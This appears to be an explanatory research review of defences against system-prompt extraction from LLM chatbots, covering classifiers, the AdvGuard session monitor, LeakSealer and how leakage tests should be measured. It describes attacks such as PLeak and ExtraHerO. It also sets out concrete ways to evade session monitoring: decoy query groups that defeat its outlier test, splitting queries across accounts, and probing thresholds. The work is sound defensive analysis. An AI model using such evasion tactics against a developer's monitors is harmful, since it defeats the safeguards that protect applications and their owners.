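The two downloadable classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard, caught most of the published requests and random variations on them. They did much worse on queries from an optimised search or a trained attacking model, although neither attack had been optimised to get past them. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that an earlier Prompt Guard made no difference to LeakAgent's score on GPT-4o. An attacker with a copy of the classifier should do better still. The classifiers also wrongly flagged some legitimate queries, up to 13 per cent for Prompt Guard 2 and 7 per cent for LLM Guard.

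The comparison may not be entirely fair to Prompt Guard 2. In a separate test on jailbreaks, the same paper reports that it flagged 99 per cent of legitimate queries and only 11 per cent of attacks, which looks as though someone swapped the labels. The main table doesn't show that problem, but the apparent error is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

Rewriting suspicious queries gave little more protection than leaving them unchanged. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 identify and revise such queries before they reached the model, which lowered the similarity score on Llama-3.1-8B only from 91.0 to 89.3. In one case, the attacker told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and asked it to check their spelling, and GPT-3.5 removed the order to disregard them but kept the spelling request.

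### Watching a whole session

AdvGuard looks for patterns across a session as well as judging each query separately. It works as follows:

1. A classifier gives the new query a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles an extraction attempt. AdvGuard blocks the query if the score is above 0.8.
2. If the query passes, AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier query in the session and links the two if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it takes 10,000 ordinary queries, finds how similar each is to its second-nearest neighbour, and uses the 80th percentile.
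3. Linked queries form groups. A group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links, so it grows with both the number of queries and their closeness. Once a group reaches 30 queries, a statistical filter checks whether its score is unusually high compared with the others.
4. If so, a small neural network examines how the links are arranged and classifies the group as extraction or legitimate use. If it classifies the group as extraction, AdvGuard refuses the rest of the session.

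The fourth step exists because honest customers also rephrase their queries. Someone polishing an email may send 30 similar queries and get a high score. The score doesn't capture how the queries are linked. Five queries might form a chain, in which each reworks the previous one, or a star, in which four rework the same original. Both have four links and can have the same total score. Neither shape is suspicious in itself, but the network can learn which combinations of shape and similarity tend to come from attacks.

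On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the filter alone wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of legitimate queries, and adding the network reduced this to 3.2 per cent. Both versions caught every extraction query. The whole system added about 33 milliseconds to each query, which few customers would notice.

The researchers also tested AdvGuard against two attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, on four models. Without a defence, the attacks recovered between 73 and 95 per cent of prompts exactly. With AdvGuard, they recovered no more than 1 per cent. AdvGuard did worst against LeakAgent on Qwen 2.5, where the recovered text still had a ROUGE-L score of 0.52, compared with 0.94 without a defence. PromptKeeper kept exact recovery just as low in the same tests, but it needs much more access than AdvGuard.

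These are good results, but the tests favoured the defence in several ways. The four models were GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and small open models from the Falcon 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. AdvGuard decides before the model sees the query, so the detector should work equally well in front of a newer model, but the attacker may behave differently. A model that resists extraction might force the attacker to send more queries, which would help AdvGuard, or to send subtler queries, which would not help it.

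How the AdvGuard tests used PLeak matters more. A PLeak attacker normally searches on a surrogate model and sends the target only a few finished queries. In the tests, the researchers sent the target every candidate the search produced, which gave the detector a long series of similar queries that a real attacker would have kept on their own machine.

The graph also does nothing until a group has 30 queries, and many attacks need fewer. The *Just Ask* agent usually succeeded on its first attempt, by that paper's generous standard. Against such an attacker, AdvGuard relies only on the classifier in its first step. That classifier caught at least 95 per cent of the extraction queries in one set of tests but only 69 per cent in another, where the researchers mixed the queries into conversations.

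Finally, PLeak and LeakAgent adapted to replies and refusals, but neither was built to evade a detector that remembers earlier queries. An attacker who had read the paper might begin with the statistical filter. It uses Grubbs' test, which measures how far the largest group score $s_{\max}$ lies above the mean $\bar s$, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$G = \frac{s_{\max}-\bar s}{\sigma}.$$

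If $k$ of the $n$ groups share the largest score, $G$ can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-k)(n-1)}{k\,n}}.$$

With 20 groups and one outlier, $G$ can reach 4.25, well above the cut-off of about 2.9 at AdvGuard's 1 per cent significance level. If three of the 20 groups are equally large and larger than the rest, $G$ can't exceed 2.32. An attacker could therefore mix the extraction queries with two equally long series of harmless ones, say about opening hours and helmet sizes. None of the three groups would then count as an outlier, and the neural network would never examine them. Nobody seems to have tried this on AdvGuard, and the first-step classifier would still check every query, but the limit on $G$ doesn't depend on the model or the wording of the queries.

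Splitting the attack between accounts is easier still. AdvGuard's threat model excludes attackers who use several accounts, because each session has its own graph. With 29 related queries per account, eleven accounts can send more than 300 without any group reaching 30. If AdvGuard resets its graphs every 24 hours, as the paper suggests, an attacker can do the same from one account in eleven days. The paper argues that such tactics require more queries and make it harder for attackers to combine what they learn. That is true if attackers have to practise on the target, but those with a replica need to send the target far fewer queries.

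### The same idea for image classifiers

Researchers have also proposed screening queries to image classifiers, and have described ways around it. An attacker who can see only a classifier's answers may try to make it misread a stop sign by submitting thousands of nearly identical images and keeping the small changes that help. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each user's queries and raising an alarm when a new image was suspiciously close to several earlier ones. The paper also described an evasion called query blinding, in which the attacker transforms each image so that the detector doesn't recognise it as similar, but can still learn what they need from the answer.

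Later detectors such as Blacklight (2022) used better ways of comparing images and did very well against the standard attacks. Feng and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the detectors in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). Their attacker used early rejections to work out how similar two images could be before the detector rejected them, then made later queries just different enough to get through. The attacks' success rates against recent detectors rose from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent.

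AdvGuard is at the stage Blacklight had reached before the attacks of 2023. It has one advantage over an image detector that rejects each suspicious query at once. Its graph produces a decision only after at least 30 related queries, so an attacker would take much longer to find the similarity threshold by trial and error. But watching the sequence of queries was attractive against image attacks because they typically need hundreds or thousands of queries, and prompt extraction may need only a handful.

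### A guard run by an outside firm

AdvGuard needs to sit in the application's gateway. In *LeakSealer*, Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues (2025) consider a defender who may be an external company and can only query the model. This defender still needs valuable data from the application's owner, namely the application's past conversations.

LeakSealer converts each past query and its reply into an embedding, simplifies the embeddings, and clusters them by topic and style. A person labels a few representative conversations from each cluster as safe or malicious. LeakSealer applies those labels to the whole cluster and uses them to train a small, fast classifier for new conversations. When customers or attackers change their habits, the defender can repeat the clustering and labelling on recent logs.

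This suits a third-party defender because the classifier learns what is normal for one application and the attacker can't download it. For Pia, it could flag an unusual number of questions about how she makes decisions, even if they would be normal for a philosophy tutor. But customers write half of every logged conversation, and some customers are attackers. A patient attacker could fill the logs with innocent questions that resemble a planned attack, hoping the reviewer labels the cluster as safe. Panebianco and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with the language model's training data, but this attack would tamper with the data used to train the classifier.

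The LeakSealer paper tests its defence on toxic conversations and on personal data leaked from retrieved documents, but not on system prompts. For personal data, LeakSealer caught 95 per cent of the leaks, and 88 per cent of its alarms were correct. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 31 per cent of the leaks. Leaked prompts may be harder to recognise than leaked names and account numbers, because a prompt has no fixed format and often reads like ordinary advice.

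### False alarms when attacks are rare

The 88 per cent figure depends on how common leaks were in the test. Together with LeakSealer's overall accuracy of 91 per cent, it implies that about half the test conversations were leaks and that the guard wrongly flagged about 13 per cent of the rest. Leaks are presumably much rarer in a real application, so most alarms would be false.

The same is true of AdvGuard, even though its false positive rate was no more than about 3.4 per cent. Suppose that one query in 10,000 is an extraction attempt. The expected number of legitimate queries that AdvGuard flags for each attack is then about

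$$9{,}999 \times 0.034 \approx 340.$$

Even if AdvGuard caught every attack, it would raise 340 false alarms for each one. LeakSealer, with a false-positive rate of 13 per cent, would raise about 1,300. When an alarm comes from the graph, AdvGuard also refuses the rest of the session, so a customer who has spent half an hour planning a cycling holiday with Pia may lose the conversation.

The tests in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* used one attack for every nine legitimate queries, which makes any guard's alarms look more reliable than they would if attacks were rarer. Some of the paper's summary scores look too high even for that ratio. In a stream of school mathematics problems, AdvGuard flagged 3.4 per cent of legitimate queries and caught 99.95 per cent of one set of attacks. At that ratio, about 77 per cent of its alarms would be correct, and the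 F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of attacks caught, would be 0.87. The paper reports 0.98, which would require roughly equal numbers of attacks and legitimate queries.

AdvGuard raised no false alarms in several of the other streams. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of stream their customers will produce. Questions about bicycle hire resemble one another, as school mathematics problems do, so Pia's customers might set off more false alarms than average.

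The developer can make false alarms less harmful by choosing a milder response than refusal. For instance, the application could answer a flagged query using a dummy prompt that contains Pia's name and opening hours but none of her private rules. The 340 customers would then get a slightly blander answer, and the attacker would get no clear sign that the query had been flagged. This would work on a closed API too, because the developer chooses which prompt to send with each query.

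## What must a test show before a defence counts as meaningful?

A false alarm annoys a customer of Pia's developer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a leak would do, which varies with what the prompt contains.

### What a leak costs

An attacker can keep using a leaked credential until the developer cancels it. If the discount code WHEEL15 takes £6 off an average hire and 500 strangers use it before anyone notices, the shop loses up to £3,000. A leaked key to the customer database could cost far more.

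The harm from a leaked business rule depends on what enforces the rule. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software risks, gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and warns that attackers could use this information to exceed the limit. But if the bank's own software checks every transfer, a customer who knows the limit still can't exceed it. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, a customer may be able to persuade the chatbot to allow a larger transfer without ever seeing the prompt. The main problem then is the missing check, although the leak saves the attacker some trial and error.

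Other rules are useful to anyone who knows them. A customer who learns that Pia gives discounts to people who mention a cheaper rival can mention one, and software can't easily check whether the rival exists.

The exact wording is mainly useful to a competitor, who saves the time needed to write and test a similar prompt. The developer can't undo this loss by changing the prompt. Copied behaviour may harm a company more, especially if its product is little more than a prompt and a rented model, but most defences against leakage do little to prevent such copying.

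A test should measure the loss that the developer is trying to prevent:

| What the attacker recovers | Main cost | What a test should count |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | Misuse until the developer cancels it | Any reply that contains it, in plain or encoded form |
| A business rule | People exploit the rule or plan around it | Whether the recovered text states the rule correctly |
| The exact wording | A competitor saves the work of writing it | How much of the text appears in the right order |
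| The behaviour | A competing product | How often the copy makes the same decisions on new questions |

### Should the prompt be a secret at all?

OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a leaked prompt contains a database password, the mistake was putting the password there. If it describes what administrators may do, ordinary software should be checking who is an administrator. OWASP adds that users will almost certainly work out many of an application's rules even if they never see the prompt's wording.

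Anthropic publishes the core instructions for its Claude apps in *System prompts*, and xAI has a public collection of prompts for its chatbot, Grok. Willison reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, wrote in a post he later deleted that the company left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

Openness helped to catch a mistake in February 2025, when users noticed a new instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI reversed it. After another unauthorised change that May, the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

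Neither Anthropic nor xAI has published all of its system prompts. Anthropic publishes only one version of its core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork are also missing. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 on instructions that did not appear in its published prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems.

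Pia's developer could also object that Anthropic and xAI have less to lose if their prompts leak. Their main product is a model, which nobody can reproduce from its system prompt. Competitors can rent the model Pia uses, so her prompt may be a large part of what makes her different. *PSM* points to marketplaces where people sell prompts, which suggests that some are worth money.

Developers also want to keep information from attackers. OWASP describes an attacker who learns from a prompt that the application forbids external links and running code, then designs an attack to get around those restrictions. It says some internal decision rules should stay confidential.

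OWASP's advice is convincing for credentials, permissions and spending limits, because ordinary software can store or enforce them. It is less helpful for instructions the model has to read to follow, such as when to offer a discount. A developer can reasonably want to protect those, provided nothing dangerous happens if the protection fails.

### How the common measures go wrong

Pia's prompt has 29 words, which makes it easy to see how each measure can mislead.

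Exact match misses every paraphrase and translation, and its strict form also misses a perfect copy that follows a greeting. An attacker may therefore have learned much of the prompt even when the exact-match rate is low, although a high rate is strong evidence of leakage.

ROUGE-L recall, a less strict measure, is the share of the prompt's words that a reply repeats in the same order, with gaps allowed (their longest common subsequence). *PSM* counts a reply as a near-verbatim leak if this share is above 0.9. If an attacker recovers all of Pia's prompt except the code, the score is $28/29 \approx 0.97$, which counts as a leak even though the attacker still can't claim a discount. If Pia reveals only WHEEL15, the score is $1/29 \approx 0.03$, which counts as a success for the defence. A reply that copies the whole prompt but changes "Never offer it otherwise" to "Always offer it otherwise"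 also scores 0.97.

The last kind of error occurs in an example from *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. The true prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the agent to refuse all three tasks scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a faithful paraphrase in a different format scores 27. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, also rates the refusal version higher, at 97 to the paraphrase's 87.

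Comparing embeddings of whole texts handles paraphrases better, but a wrong digit in a discount code barely changes the score. The comparison also needs a baseline from a model that never had the prompt, as in the PromptKeeper tests, because texts on the same subject score high even when nothing has leaked.

A language model acting as judge can recognise a paraphrase and notice a missing "never", but it can still miss a leak. In one of the *PSM* tests, on GPT-4.1-mini with a collection of general task instructions, adding a decoy prompt raised near-verbatim leakage from 45 to 51 per cent, while the leakage rate reported by the judge fell from 42 to 21 per cent. The real prompt was still in the replies, so the decoy text probably confused the judge.

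A better test for business rules would list the rules in advance and ask the judge about each one. Pia's list might include her two-sentence limit, the discount for people who mention a rival, and the ban on offering it to anyone else. The result would show which rules leaked, and a person could check a sample of the judge's answers. The test should also score everything the attacker has learned by the end, since one reply might reveal the sentence limit and another the discount rule.

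### Measuring leaks from longer prompts and agents

Many system prompts are much longer than Pia's and describe tools, procedures and output formats. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* studied these with the ExtraHerO attack. The attack starts from a template of a typical system prompt, with gaps for parts such as the role, workflow and tools. After each reply, a language model updates the reconstruction and identifies what is still missing, and the next query asks about that. The attack stops when new replies add almost nothing, and tries a different direction when they look invented.

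The paper also proposes structural keyword matching, in which a language model lists the important terms in the true prompt, such as the assistant's name, specialist concepts and tool names. The score is the share of these terms that appear in the attacker's reconstruction. It gives no credit for filler, but it doesn't measure how the terms relate to each other. A reconstruction in which everyone is offered WHEEL15 could score as well as one with the correct rule.

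Similarity and keyword scores often did not match. One older attack on MobileAgent, an agent that operates a phone, produced text that scored 74 out of 100 for similarity to the real prompt but contained none of its keywords. Keyword recovery also varied between agents. ExtraHerO recovered 77 per cent of MobileAgent's keywords but only 4 per cent of those of SeeAct, a web agent, possibly in part because SeeAct's prompt contains very long tool descriptions.

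Even high scores on both measures can be misleading. In one example, an inventory assistant responded to the older attack RememberTheStart with an empty stock report and a statement that it lacked the information to answer. This looks like a reply any customer could get, but it scored 83 for similarity and matched 43 per cent of the keywords, probably because the prompt specified the report's format. The attacker had learned the format but not the rule for when to reorder stock.

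The third proposal, adversarial utility, measures how much a recovered prompt helps with a later attack. This helps show whether secrecy denies attackers useful information. When the researchers tried to make a GPT-4o chatbot print a set phrase, they succeeded 13 per cent of the time without a recovered prompt and 77 per cent with the one ExtraHerO had recovered.

However, the wording of the attack also differed between the two conditions, so the recovered prompt may not have caused all of the improvement. There is good reason to doubt that it did, because prompts recovered by output2prompt contained less than 1 per cent of the true keywords on average, yet the attack using them succeeded 41 per cent of the time. A fair comparison would use the same wording in every condition and include a system prompt from an unrelated application. Until someone runs one, the result is only weak evidence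 that a leaked prompt makes later attacks easier.

The choice of measure also matters in the paper's test of an instruction not to disclose the prompt. With this instruction, the ExtraHerO attack's keyword score fell by 71 per cent, from 49.9 to 14.6, while its similarity score fell by 11 per cent, from 81.4 to 72.6.

The keyword result probably better reflects what the attacker lost, but it isn't strong evidence that the instruction works, because the paper doesn't give the number of prompts in this test. The paper also describes all six attacks as largely degraded, but the keyword scores of output2prompt and PRSA rose slightly. Those two attacks infer a prompt from how the application describes itself, so an instruction to keep the text secret may have little effect on them.

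### What an average can hide

The same paper reports that in the main tests on 150 chatbot prompts, ExtraHerO recovered an average of 31 per cent of the keywords, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The attack may have recovered nearly everything from some prompts and very little from others, but many other patterns could produce the same average. A developer with one prompt to protect would want to know which pattern occurred.

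The figure of 8 per cent for the optimised suffix on GPT-5-mini has the same problem. *PSM* tried 59 requests on each of 30 prompts, or 1,770 trials in all. For each request it calculated the share of prompts that leaked, and then averaged those shares. If $z_{ia}$ is 1 when request $a$ recovers prompt $i$, and 0 otherwise, the average is

$$\frac{1}{30 \times 59}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\sum_{a=1}^{59} z_{ia}.$$

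An average success rate of 8 per cent across 30 prompts, with 59 requests each, means about 142 successes. At least three prompts must have leaked, since each can account for at most 59 successes. But all 30 could have leaked four or five times each. The suffix might therefore have protected anywhere from none to 27 of the prompts against every request.

An attacker who has recovered the prompt doesn't care whether the other 58 requests would have worked. The more useful figure is the share of prompts that leak at least once:

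$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\max_{a}\, z_{ia}.$$

The share of prompts that an attacker recovers lies somewhere between 10 and 100 per cent for the suffix. It also depends on how many queries the attacker can send. An attacker who picks ten of the 59 queries at random recovers about 10 per cent of the prompts if the successes are concentrated in three prompts, and about 60 per cent if they are spread as evenly as possible. A test should therefore report the leak rate per prompt for several budgets, such as one, ten and 100 queries.

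The number of prompts limits the conclusions too. Suppose that none of 30 prompts had leaked to any request. If they were a random sample, the true leak rate $p$ for similar prompts could still be almost 10 per cent, because

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\text{when}\quad p \approx 0.095.$$

Sending more requests to the same 30 prompts wouldn't improve this bound. Researchers need more prompts for that, preferably from real applications.

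### Counting the harm to legitimate users

A low leak rate is easy to achieve by refusing every query. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose measuring security and usefulness together, over whole sessions. They work at Lakera, a company that sells this kind of protection. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers who never succeed, however many messages they send. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of legitimate users who finish without the defence blocking any of their messages. The developer then chooses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and looks for the defence with the highest

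$$V = (1-\lambda)\,\text{AFR} + \lambda\,\text{SCR}.$$

For example, suppose one guard stops 95 per cent of attackers but interrupts 30 per cent of customers, and another stops 85 per cent of attackers and interrupts 2 per cent of customers. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the second guard scores higher, at 0.915 against 0.825. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first scores higher, at 0.900 against 0.876. The developer has to choose the weight, and so has to state how much each kind of failure matters to them.

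Counting the sessions that contain a wrongful refusal also reveals harm that a rate per message can hide. If a guard has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly blocking each message, and its errors are independent, a customer who sends ten messages has a $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26$ per cent chance of at least one refusal. Real errors aren't independent, so a test should use complete conversations where possible.

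Pfister and colleagues tested these ideas with Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a system prompt. In October and November 2024 they collected about 280,000 messages from 15,000 players. They randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application, and varied the order of the intermediate defences. Players received hints about the defence on each level, which gave many of them some knowledge of how it worked.

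The hardest level combined a detailed instruction, a check for certain words and a second model that looked for attacks. The players who tried it had already beaten each defence separately, but only 3 to 6 per cent of them succeeded, depending on the application. When the researchers tried a selection of attacks against each of the three defences, only 14.5 per cent failed against every one, which helps to explain why the combination did better. Giving the application a narrower job also made the password harder to extract on average.

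But the attacker failure rate depends partly on the players' patience. A session ended when the player found the password or stopped playing, so someone who got bored after five messages counted as a failed attacker. Someone trying to steal a valuable prompt might send 500. Players could also confirm that they had the right password, which a real attacker usually can't do with a system prompt. A useful test would fix the number of queries and make the attacker decide when the recovered text was good enough.

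Pfister and colleagues tested defences on 1,000 ordinary requests from legitimate users and 60 borderline ones that they had written to look suspicious. For most defences, completion rates differed greatly between the two sets. Pia's developer should therefore test with customers who ask for a translation or want to know why they didn't get a discount, as well as people asking about opening hours.

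A defence can make replies worse without causing refusals. Strong protective instructions made the models' ordinary replies noticeably shorter and changed their content. The completion rate doesn't measure these changes, so a defence written into the prompt needs a separate test of the replies. For Pia, the test could check whether she still gives correct prices, keeps to two sentences and offers the discount to the right people.

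The researchers also tried ending a session after three flagged messages. With the combined defence, this stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that none of the defences had caught individually, because those attackers had usually set off a defence earlier. But an attacker with a second account could start again. The effect on customers is also uncertain, because the researchers built the legitimate sessions by combining unrelated requests at random. A real customer whose first question is wrongly flagged may well ask more questions of the same kind and lose the whole conversation.

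These models are old, and stealing a password is only one kind of prompt leakage. The approach still applies to newer models and other secrets, as long as the test defines a successful theft by what the developer wants to protect.

### Which attacker does each defence stop?

The next table compares the main defences against four attackers. "Expect failure" is a judgement based partly on attacks against similar defences, because researchers haven't tested every combination.

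| Defence | Sends published requests unchanged | Adapts to replies, using one account | Knows the design, and practises or trains on a replica | Asks only ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Helps on some models | Small effect | Expect failure | Little or no effect |
| Optimised suffix | Stops most requests | Untested | Expect failure | Little or no effect |
| Query classifier | Stops most requests | Weaker against unfamiliar wording | Expect failure | Little or no effect |
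| Session monitoring | Helps if the attack takes many queries | Strong in tests on small models | Avoidable with few queries or several accounts | May notice unusual numbers of questions |
| Filter for copied words | Stops copies but misses paraphrases | Fails if the attacker asks for a translation | Expect failure | Little or no effect |
| Replacing suspicious replies | Strong in tests on small models | Strong in tests on small models | Untested | Some protection, but less useful replies |
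| Embeddings or a vector instead of text | Strong in tests on open models | Probably strong | Probably protects the wording | Little or no effect |
| Keeping a credential out of the prompt | Protects the credential | Protects the credential | Protects the credential | Protects the credential |

The last row assumes that the model can't fetch the credential and pass it on. If Pia can request a code for a customer, the software that issues codes has to limit how many each person gets.

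### How to word a claim

"Blocks 95 per cent of attacks" leaves out nearly everything a developer needs to know. A better claim would follow this pattern:

> The attacker sees [outputs] through [service], knows [details of the defence], can train [models] on [data], and may send [number] queries from [number] accounts. This attacker recovered [asset] from [number] of [number] prompts protected by [defence] on [model and settings], as measured by [measure]. In conversations from [source], the defence blocked [share] of legitimate queries and interrupted [share] of legitimate sessions.

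The knowledge entry should record whether the attacker had a working copy of the defence or only a description. If the attacker practised on a replica, the claim should include the number of practice queries separately, because the developer can't limit those. The claim should also include any change the defence made to ordinary replies.

Here is the same pattern applied to the optimised suffix in *PSM*:

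The attacker sees only the text of replies through an API, knows nothing about the defensive suffix, trains no models, and sends each of 59 published requests once to each prompt. The test sets no account limit. With the suffix on GPT-5-mini, each request recovered the meaning of 8 per cent of the 30 synthetic application prompts on average, as judged by a language model. Between 3 and 30 of the prompts leaked to at least one request. The test did not measure how often the suffix made the model refuse legitimate users.

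The paper's usefulness score for ordinary replies isn't a false positive rate. In its tests, the models also chose the likeliest token each time unless otherwise noted. An application that samples more randomly could refuse a request once and leak the prompt when the attacker repeats it.

This claim still helps a developer choose between the suffix and a plain instruction, which let through 28 per cent in the same test, but it gives them no reason to expect that their own prompt would stay secret through all 59 requests. If the researchers kept the result of each request on each prompt, they could replace "between 3 and 30" with the actual number without running another query.
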